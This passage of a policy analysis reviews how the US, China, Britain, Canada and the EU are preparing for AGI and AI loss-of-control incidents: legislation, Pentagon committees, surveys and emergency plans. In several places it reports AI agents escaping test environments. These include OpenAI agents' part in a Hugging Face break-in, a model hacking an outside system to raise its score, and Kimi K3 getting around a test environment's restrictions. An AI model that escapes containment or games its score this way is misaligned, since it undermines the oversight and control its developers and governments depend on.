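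*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd et al.) argues that to benefit from AI, humanity needs an ecosystem in which people coexist with AI and keep meaningful agency, and a security architecture stable enough for people to build that ecosystem. Each depends on the other. By this standard, a halt would allow more time for both. Rideout would mainly help with stability, so a country could follow it perfectly and still have no way to deal with a misaligned superintelligence of its own.

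### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. After another summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

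The incident channel is the most practical of these steps. It resembles the back channel that players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted, and it could help one government convince the other that an AI agent's escape was an accident. But a government can share only what it knows, and OpenAI was slow to recognise that its own agents were involved in the Hugging Face break-in. With a similar delay, the US government could deny responsibility in good faith while China prepared to retaliate.

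The announced results include no limits on training, no inspections and no promise by either country to leave the other's AI projects alone, so they commit neither country to a halt or to the restraint that Mazarr proposes. The most specific promise that either side described was to keep humans involved, which would not have prevented the false alarm at sea. A human analyst questioned the chatbot and produced the report, and human officers prepared to board the ship. The officers stopped because officials went back to the original intelligence, which a promise of human involvement does not require.

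## What Congress and the Pentagon have done to prepare

Congress's clearest instruction to plan for AGI is section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025. It required the Secretary of Defense to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Eight months after that deadline, public records do not show whether the committee exists.

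### What section 1535 requires

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (AGORA, 2025) lists 13 officials as members of the committee. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The others are the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries, and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

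These people control forces, purchasing and budgets, so they could act on their own conclusions. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, whose office oversees guidance for the Pentagon's contingency plans, is not on the list, though the Secretary of Defense may add people from elsewhere in the department.

The committee has six tasks:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI, and for reducing its risks;
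- analyse how AI models and related technologies could lead to AGI, over several time horizons;
- assess where adversaries' AI is heading, including any pursuit of AGI;
- study how advanced AI in military networks would affect future commanders;
- draw up a strategy for adopting advanced AI, with guardrails, ways for humans to override it, resource needs and measurable goals;
- develop defences against adversaries' use of advanced AI.

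The second task is close to a request for AGI timelines, but the committee doesn't have to give dates or probabilities. None of the six tasks requires a contingency plan, so the committee could complete them all without deciding who would take charge if a model escaped or what evidence would justify shutting one down.

The Deputy Secretary must report the findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027, the same year the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher.

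### Changes to Senator Rounds's bill

Section 1535 grew out of a bill that Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced on 31 July 2025. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) has the same co-chairs, the same named members and the same three dates, but Congress changed much of the rest:

| | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
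| Subject | AGI | Advanced AI, including systems that approach or achieve AGI |
| Definition of AGI | Systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Safeguards | Ethical and policy guardrails | Also technical guardrails, a policy on reducing risks, and a study of human override |
| Money | Options such as purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | A broad estimate of funding, staff and infrastructure needs |
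| Meetings | No rule | At least once every three months |

The additions on risk and human override are improvements, and the wider scope makes the committee useful even if AGI is far off. But the compromise text doesn't define AGI, so the committee could write mostly about today's AI agents and still claim to have covered it. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition to explain the text.

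### Whether the committee exists

In *The NDAA*, written for LawAI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public material by 30 June showing whether the Pentagon had created the committee on time or held a first meeting. No later public record appears to settle the question. The lack of public records does not prove neglect, because the law does not require the Pentagon to announce either step and the report is not due until January.

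Even a committee created on time might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, so its busy members may hand the work to subordinates with less authority. Some similar committees have spurred the Pentagon to act on software and autonomous systems, but others have done little more than satisfy a reporting requirement.

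On 3 March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days. His letter, in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), suggests questions more specific than the statute: how precisely the Pentagon can estimate the gap between American and Chinese models, how it would know that China was close to automating AI research, and whether it could find a secret data centre from power use, cooling and chip deliveries.

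Answers to these questions would give the government the beginnings of a warning system focused on China. Epoch AI's study of Horinger is a partial answer to the third. But the letter includes no question about what the Pentagon would do if an American company lost control of a model.

Congress will find it easier to follow the team that Section 1533 of the same act creates to assess the Pentagon's AI models, because the Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of each major milestone. But the team has until June 2027 to finish its assessment method, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and systems used solely for research or testing don't count. A very powerful model used by only a few specialists could therefore go unassessed.

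### The proposed AGI Preparedness Initiative

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed something much closer to contingency planning. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have added an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to the fiscal 2027 defence bill. The chief digital and AI officer would have had to:

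- run classified and unclassified exercises on AGI crises;
- write response plans that explain how the Pentagon would work with AI developers, operators of computing clusters and other officials;
- identify missing powers, staff and relationships that could prevent the plans from working;
- define tiers of AGI by the abilities that matter most for security;
- set up a cell of analysts to follow progress in China and other rival states;
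- assess whether the Pentagon should run its own secure AGI project.

The first three duties would have filled the main gap in section 1535 by requiring exercises to expose problems, plans to address them, and a review of whether the department had the powers those plans assumed. The chief digital and AI officer would also have had a year to develop a plan for working the findings into joint military planning, including updates to contingency plans.

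To make sure that staff understood the subject, Harrigan's proposal would also have required at least half of the technical staff to have graduate education or equivalent experience in AI or a related field. An exchange programme would have sent staff to leading AI laboratories for at least 90 days at a time. The text specified no funding for any of this.

It is unclear whether the House voted on the amendment. Members submit amendments to the Rules Committee, which decides which reach the floor. Harrigan had already won five amendments when the House Armed Services Committee approved the bill on 4 June. The ones he publicised, according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA*, concerned equipment repairs, nuclear power for forces in the Indo-Pacific, Chinese optical fibre and ammunition that allies can share. In July, Basumallik and colleagues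 summarised the AI provisions in the committee versions of the bill as covering autonomous weapons, procurement and adversaries' AI, without mentioning AGI preparedness.

### The June 2026 directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which covers AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies and deals overwhelmingly with adoption. The memorandum directs agencies to bring in the most advanced models quickly from several vendors and to build high-security computing facilities. It also orders an update of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and rescinds Biden's memorandum of October 2024. The summary in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* does not mention AGI.

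Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the directive as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The Pentagon had already made that choice in its January AI strategy, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Some of the directive's measures would help in an AGI emergency anyway. It creates a reserve of experts from outside government, whom officials could call on to assess a dangerous model. It offers AI companies help protecting their technology from foreign threats. It also requires agencies to make sure the AI systems they field are robust, steerable and controllable.

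Another measure requires agencies to ensure that nobody, including the developer, can disable or modify an AI system without prior approval if the armed forces depend on it. The Pentagon has good reason to want this, since a vendor could otherwise switch off a system during an operation. But a developer that discovered a dangerous fault might have to wait for permission to shut the model down. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by authorizing a duty officer to approve a shutdown at any hour.

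The directive also tells agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a company might worry that it would lose government business if it restricted a model it considered unsafe.

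### Staffing at the Pentagon's AI office

The Pentagon is also short of people to oversee the AI it already has. In February 2026, the office in charge of its Responsible AI programme, which is meant to make AI systems safe and trustworthy, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports this figure from an October audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress.

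That month the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, or 126 for each of the office's three staff. If all ten posts had been filled, there would have been about 38 each. The armed services and defence agencies carry out most of the work, so the three did not have to check every system themselves. But those organisations need guidance, and the council that should have coordinated them did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials told GAO they had been busy with other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Joint Staff and Air Force officials said they had run into problems while the council was not meeting.

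This is a poor precedent for the steering committee, which has no staff of its own either, although the law at least requires it to meet every three months. It would also have been a difficult starting point for Harrigan's initiative, because the same chief digital and AI officer oversees Responsible AI. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved that officer down a level, to report to an under secretary instead of the Deputy Secretary. By October 2026 the office had apparently become the Super Intelligence Office, which Soldier Systems Daily (2026) describes as responsible for getting AI tools to the armed forces "at speed and scale".

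The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to address the staffing needs and to define the council's role and meeting schedule. It may have filled some posts since February, but more staff would not necessarily mean more work on dangerous AI. According to GAO, the January strategy defines Responsible AI as using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Staff who follow that definition could spend their time removing developers' restrictions.

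### What current and former officials expect

On 2 September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology published *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of people who work on national security. It had 111 respondents, 87% of whom were serving or had served in the US government. Their median government experience was ten years, and they included former under secretaries and retired generals.

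The survey defined "AGI-like" systems as future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median respondent expected them in 2032, and 80% expected them by 2035. These dates are much later than those some forecasters gave in November, but soon enough to matter to officials who plan weapons and budgets years ahead.

The respondents were also asked about risk:

| Question | Answers |
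|---|---|
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%; 87% of respondents said at least 10% |
| Will reliable warning signs come before an AGI-like system? | 39% confident, 39% sceptical, 5% very confident |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents said at least 10% |
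| What are the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats? | Speed of response (59%), laws and regulations (48%), coordination with companies (38%) |

The wide range of answers on human control may partly reflect the question's wording. One respondent could have counted a brief escape during a test, and another only a lasting loss of control over powerful systems. Under the looser reading, the Hugging Face break-in would already count. The survey closed on 15 July, six days before OpenAI announced its part in that incident, so respondents might have answered differently a week later.

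*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release from the Institute for Security and Technology, overstates a survey result when it says that a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. Only 56 people gave usable answers about both the risk and their limit. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, and 16% put both in the same range. The majority is therefore about 34 people, or 31% of all respondents, and some of those who put both in the same range may have thought the risk was slightly below their limit.

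The survey also does not represent officials in general. The researchers invited people through their professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Of the respondents, 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and people who worry about AI were probably more willing to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about it. The results could depend heavily on who chose to answer. In the extreme case where everyone who did not reply to the 350 invitations would have put the chance of losing control below 10%, the share who put it at 10% or higher would fall from 87% to about 28%. The published results also combine answers from current officials with answers from former ones, who no longer make policy.

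The Future of Life Institute funded the survey. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The report states that supporters do not determine its conclusions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge most of the sampling problems.

The written answers are more useful than the percentages for finding gaps. Respondents said that officials had no process for deciding how to respond to a warning about loss of control, and that the government could not test advanced models independently. One described colleagues who "think they have time to act, react, and plan". Many respondents have attended the meetings where such decisions would be made, and their complaints match what players said in RAND's exercises.

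Respondents agreed most strongly on the narrower question of nuclear weapons, with 96% saying that humans must make any decision to use them. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved similar language that would bar AI from decisions to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

### Three proposals for frontier AI

Section 1535 covers only the Pentagon, while most of the dangerous models are inside private companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would give the government power over those companies. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much further they go:

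| Proposal | Monitoring | Power to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Evaluations, with approval required before an advanced model's release | Refuse approval or block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Evaluations, with government evaluators inside companies | Block a dangerous model or limit how fast capabilities grow |

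Any of the three would go beyond the voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409 and give officials a clearer legal basis than they had in June, when they used export controls to get Anthropic's models withdrawn. But approval before release would not by itself cover a model that a company keeps for internal use, as Anthropic did with Model 2.

Government evaluators inside companies would have a better chance of seeing such a model. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would give companies a financial reason to take alerts like OpenAI's in June seriously.

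The power to limit how fast capabilities grow most directly addresses the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, but it would be hard to use. If the legal limit were twice the earlier pace, a company that METR estimated at 1.3 to 3 times that pace could be well below the limit or far above it. A regulator would need better measurements, or a rule that companies must slow down unless they can show they are under the limit.

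Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take effect only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, after the year in which the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher. The draft had one Republican backer in early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then will have to be reintroduced.

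## Preparations in China, Britain, Canada and the European Union

The bills before Congress would give American officials power over the companies that train most of the world's leading models. China already regulates its own developers, while Britain, Canada and the European Union have to prepare for models that foreign companies control. These governments have adopted measures that mostly concern AI incidents in general. AGI appears mainly in scenario studies and advisers' reports, which don't commit any government to act.

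### China's national emergency plan

In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a National Emergency Response Plan for disasters of every kind. The plan gives AI a smaller role than *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* suggests. The text printed in Zhengzhou Daily (2025) mentions AI once, in a list of things officials should monitor that also includes earthquakes, infectious diseases, plant pests, food safety and unusual movements in finance. A separate section defines the emergencies the plan covers, and it includes cybersecurity and data-security incidents but not AI.

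Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, infer from the list that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. The list is thin evidence for this, since it also includes plant pests, but Xi Jinping's statements are better evidence. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that China should establish early warning and emergency response systems for AI. According to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he called for such systems again in July 2026 and spoke of measures to "forestall loss of control".

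Chinese officials would probably treat an escaped model as a cybersecurity incident. The plan's general rules would then settle several questions that remain open in the United States:

- The organisation involved must try to contain the incident immediately and report it to local officials, who may not delay or hide the news.
- The Party's cyberspace office, which doubles as the internet regulator, coordinates the national response to cybersecurity incidents.
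- Officials normally hold a press conference within 24 hours of a major incident.
- If an extreme event is improbable but very dangerous, officials should raise the level of response decisively.
- Officials can requisition property during an emergency, and can suspend business and production after issuing a warning.
- The agencies that write emergency plans must rehearse them regularly.

The same rules also cover floods and factory explosions, so they leave the exact triggers to more specialised plans. They generally put the provincial government in charge at first, even in the worst incidents. Provincial control suits a flood better than software spreading through networks, although command moves up a level when an incident crosses provincial borders.

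### The guide for generative AI services

China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of a disaster into four phases. In September 2025 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, applied them to companies that offer generative AI services. Zhang and colleagues call its guide the country's first attempt at a structured emergency playbook for this kind of AI. They would add measures against catastrophes:

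| Phase | What the guide asks of companies | What Zhang and colleagues would add |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Response teams, escalation procedures, training and drills | Precautions agreed in advance for each dangerous ability |
| Monitoring and early warning | Real-time monitoring of what goes into and comes out of a model | Regular tests for dangerous abilities, and a watch for models copying themselves |
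| Response and rescue | Suspending the service, retraining the model, telling regulators | Cutting off a dangerous model inside the company as well |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Audits and updated manuals | Investigations that do not assign blame, and exercises based on near misses |

The guide sorts incidents into four levels of severity. The highest includes a flood of AI-generated misinformation that threatens national security, and the second highest includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks in the guide and none to loss of control, but said the response teams and reporting channels could later help with more dangerous incidents.

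That is plausible for a chatbot already on sale, but less so for an accident like OpenAI's in July 2026, which began in an internal test. The guide is for companies that provide services, and China's registration rules apply to models offered to the public. A Chinese developer could probably use a powerful model internally, much as Anthropic did with Model 2, without falling under either.

### Loss of control in Chinese policy

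Chinese officials discuss loss of control more openly in TC260's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the framework's 2024 edition said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 edition added that AI could make a sudden leap in intelligence before doing these things.

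TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate and might advance beyond human foresight and control. One of its examples, a model that broke out of its test environment and hacked a real outside system to get a better score, closely matches the Hugging Face break-in.

In May 2026 Chinese regulators jointly issued guidelines for AI agents, telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The regulators named "operational loss of control" as a risk and said users should keep the final decision over what an agent does.

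None of these documents is a plan for AGI. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI could escape human control but ranked the danger a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. This fits Chan's view that Chinese policymakers are not trying to build AGI, though METR's findings at Anthropic may have made the ranking look outdated in Beijing too.

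Outsiders know little about how Chinese companies prepare. Of 13 developers that Concordia AI surveyed, only three had published results from risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves but has not released the findings. Three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Of the 20 companies that made this promise, eight had not kept it by December 2025, including all three Chinese companies.

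The Chinese state has people who can test models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, it rated nine of them medium risk but kept most of the reported results anonymous. Zhang and colleagues report that it rated two as high risk. In July 2026 the authorities began building a national safety benchmark. According to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, it addresses data leaks and hallucinations. These problems have little to do with AGI.

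Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make registration depend on tests for catastrophic risks and on a frontier safety policy, in which a developer commits to precautions before its models reach dangerous abilities. They found a precedent in a February 2024 draft standard, which called for companies to watch for models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological weapons. The standard issued in April 2025 covers 31 risks, mostly about content, discrimination, commercial fairness and personal rights.

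Chinese regulators responded quickly to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread through the country's technology companies and local governments in early 2026. By March, central regulators had moved to restrict it in government agencies and state-owned companies, and the national cyber emergency centre had warned that it might delete emails and core data by misreading instructions. But those organisations already take orders from the state, and stopping an agent that was resisting regulators would be much harder than restricting a product there.

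### Britain's scenarios and risk register

The British government has studied AGI-like futures without adopting a plan for them. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, updates scenarios first developed in 2023 and is labelled "not a statement of policy". According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the five scenarios range from slow progress with less disruption than expected to a take-off with large economic effects. The Government Office for Science wants officials to use the scenarios to test whether a policy would hold up in each one.

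Mengesha and colleagues point out that the scenarios describe possible worlds but not how to respond to them. A department could use them to learn that its policy would fail in an AI take-off and still not know who would shut down a data centre.

Britain's register of national risks guides emergency planning but barely covers AGI. Mengesha and colleagues report that the register and the security assessment behind it treat AI as a chronic influence on other risks rather than an acute risk, and that neither AGI nor a sudden loss of control counts as an emergency in its own right. British planners leave some improbable extreme events out of the assessment altogether, while Chinese officials have instructions to respond forcefully to such events.

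The National Capabilities Assessment, in which the government checks what it could do in a crisis, may be a better starting point. The 2026 assessment covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities, and for the first time a separate team looked for weaknesses in it. Officials could put the take-off scenario through the same process without having to agree on how likely it is.

### The AI Security Institute and the Manchester Compact

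Britain's main strength is the AI Security Institute, whose staff test models from the leading American companies. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of one of the institute's test environments.

The institute can reach the prime minister quickly. On Sunday 29 November it sent Andy Burnham a letter about companies using AI to build their next models, and he read from it the next day at the House of Commons Liaison Committee, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The institute said there was evidence that this use of AI was speeding up development, but that nobody knew how far it would go. It also told Burnham that no known method ensures that a model always behaves as its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026).

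In answers to MPs, Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" (Self, *Burnham*, 2026) and made two main announcements (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, and Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

The proposed compact covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. It concerns advanced AI in general rather than AGI, although self-improving AI prompted the proposal. It would need other governments' agreement and was only a proposal in early December.

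The Cabinet committee is a smaller step, but Burnham can take it without anyone else's consent. It could settle disputes between departments and decide in advance which minister leads if a developer reports an escaped model, but it could not make the developer report. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) mentions planned cybersecurity reviews and legislation. Business Quarter reported, however, that Burnham wanted international principles to come before the dedicated AI bill that a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

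### The Canadian workshop

The Canadian exercise dealt with AGI more directly. The Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation gathered about 30 people in Ottawa on 26 March 2025, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight office, supplied facilitators for two of the discussion groups.

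*AI National Security Scenarios* combines five rates of progress, two levels of human control, and three possible numbers of leading developers. That gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 possible futures for 2030, from which the organisers selected five:

| Scenario | What happens | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI stays near its current level | Misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | AI advances quickly but remains short of AGI | People gradually lose their role in decisions |
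| Hypercompetition | At least two actors control superintelligence | Very fast, AI-driven war |
| Hyperpower | One actor controls superintelligence | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | Nobody controls it | Human extinction |

Every scenario goes beyond AGI, which the organisers thought would be a brief stage because its owner could run many copies at high speed and soon reach superintelligence. They included two futures with controllable superintelligence because some companies and policymakers are counting on it, although the organisers considered such control highly unlikely. They chose extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them, so the selection is not evidence of what participants expected.

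Canada could carry out some of the recommendations itself, such as strengthening its defences against cyberattacks, improving its detection of new pathogens, and limiting automation in critical infrastructure. It has nowhere near the power to carry out others, such as preventing anyone in the world from developing AGI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. The report also suggests agreements on arms control and on rules for sabotage and retaliation, which would mainly bind the United States and China.

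Officials from the Privy Council Office, which is at the centre of government, took part in the discussion, but this does not make the recommendations government policy. The published report states that its contents do not necessarily reflect the views of participants or their organisations.

### The European Union's law and the proposed preparedness report

The European Union has gone furthest in adopting binding rules for powerful models. Its AI Act places legal duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, and those that don't sign it must show compliance by other means. The code explicitly covers loss of control, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and weapons of mass destruction.

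A developer that follows the code defines risk tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. It also estimates when its models might pass the highest tier. That estimate could give European officials something close to an early warning of AGI-level abilities, though it comes from the developer itself.

The code's reporting deadlines are shorter than California's usual 15 days. A developer has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI would not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in sooner under either deadline, because a company cannot report its part in an incident before learning of that part.

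The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate these models, tell a developer to restrict or withdraw one from the European market, and fine a developer that refuses. In June 2026, American officials had no comparable law and used export controls for the same purpose.

These rules regulate companies but don't set out how European governments would respond to AGI. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, RAND, December 2025) argues that Europe needs a strategy for this. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, and says AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. It also says Europe doesn't know enough about progress in frontier AI and has little influence over the supply of AI.

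Under one proposal, the president of the European Commission would commission an "AGI Preparedness Report" on three questions: how Europe can benefit economically without losing its sovereignty, how its institutions and societies can prepare for rapid change, and how it can strengthen international stability. The lead author would need technical credibility and the highest political standing, and would present the findings to the European Council, where the member states' leaders meet.

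Negele and colleagues would ideally allow six months for the report, about half the time taken by Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness, which was commissioned in a similar way. If the Commission had ordered the report as soon as the study appeared, it would have been due in June 2026. It would have been a strategy rather than a contingency plan, because none of the three questions is about who would take charge in an emergency.

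### Powers, staff, access and rehearsal

| | China | Britain | Canada | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Registration of public models; broad emergency powers | General emergency law | General emergency law | Fines and withdrawal from the market |
| Technical staff | State-affiliated testers and standards bodies | AI Security Institute | An AI safety institute founded in 2024 | The Commission's AI Office |
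| Access to developers | Authority over domestic companies | Agreements with foreign companies | Mainly through companies' and allies' cooperation | A legal right to evaluate models on its market |
| Rehearsal | Regular drills required for emergency plans | Review of all 23 response capabilities | One-day scenarios workshop | RAND exercises with officials in three member states |

China has the strongest position on paper, because its government has both emergency powers and authority over the companies. But the officials who hold these powers may not understand the technology. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both China and the United States, authority often belongs to people who lack the capacity to evaluate frontier models, rather than to those who know most about testing models.

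Britain has a similar mismatch. Its AI Security Institute has more experience of testing frontier models than most governments have, but it cannot order a company to do anything. Ministers could make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, perhaps to shut down computers in Britain, but could not use them against data centres abroad.

The rehearsals are hard to compare. Chinese rules require drills, but this does not show that anyone has rehearsed an AI emergency. The Canadian workshop explored possible futures. The European exercises made officials respond to a crisis, though the crisis was a wave of cybercrime rather than AGI. Britain's institute and Mila in Quebec helped RAND design the European exercises, so Britain and Canada have some of the expertise needed to run their own.

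### Governments without a leading developer

Canada has Cohere and France has Mistral, but neither company trains the most capable models. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American. All three governments therefore depend on foreign companies for evidence about the most capable models and on foreign governments to contain any that escape. When Anthropic declined to give a British parliamentary committee the unredacted version of METR's report, the committee had little leverage. If a model escaped from an American company, British officials could protect their own networks but could not order the company to stop.

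They can also lose access to a model because of another government's decision. A European bank that relied on Anthropic's most advanced models for cyberdefence would have lost them under the US export controls of June 2026, and its own government would have had no formal say.

The European Union has more influence than Britain or Canada because its market is large, and a developer that wants European customers has to accept European rules. This influence is weakest over models that a company keeps for internal research, because they earn it nothing in Europe, yet these are the models AGI planners most need to influence. Ordering a model off the European market can also hurt Europe more than the developer if attackers can still use the model elsewhere and European defenders cannot.

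Open-weight models are easier to study. Britain's AI Security Institute can run a model like Kimi K3 on its own computers without asking the Chinese government for permission. But criminals can run it too, and tests done after the weights are released come too late to prevent the model from spreading.

The remaining options are domestic resilience and international agreements. The Canadian report recommends that governments lay the foundations for agreements that the leading AI powers could join later. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to catch up if only the United States and China halt, so the leading powers would eventually need those countries to take part as well.

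The Manchester Compact is an attempt at such an agreement, and the G20 includes the United States, China, Canada and the European Union. American support is uncertain. At the United Nations in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, who directs White House science policy, said that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. A voluntary compact would be much weaker than central control. Xi has already said that AI should always remain under human control, so a statement of principle may be achievable. Incident disclosure and independent checks would be more useful to governments that cannot inspect the companies themselves, but they would require Washington and Beijing to reveal more.
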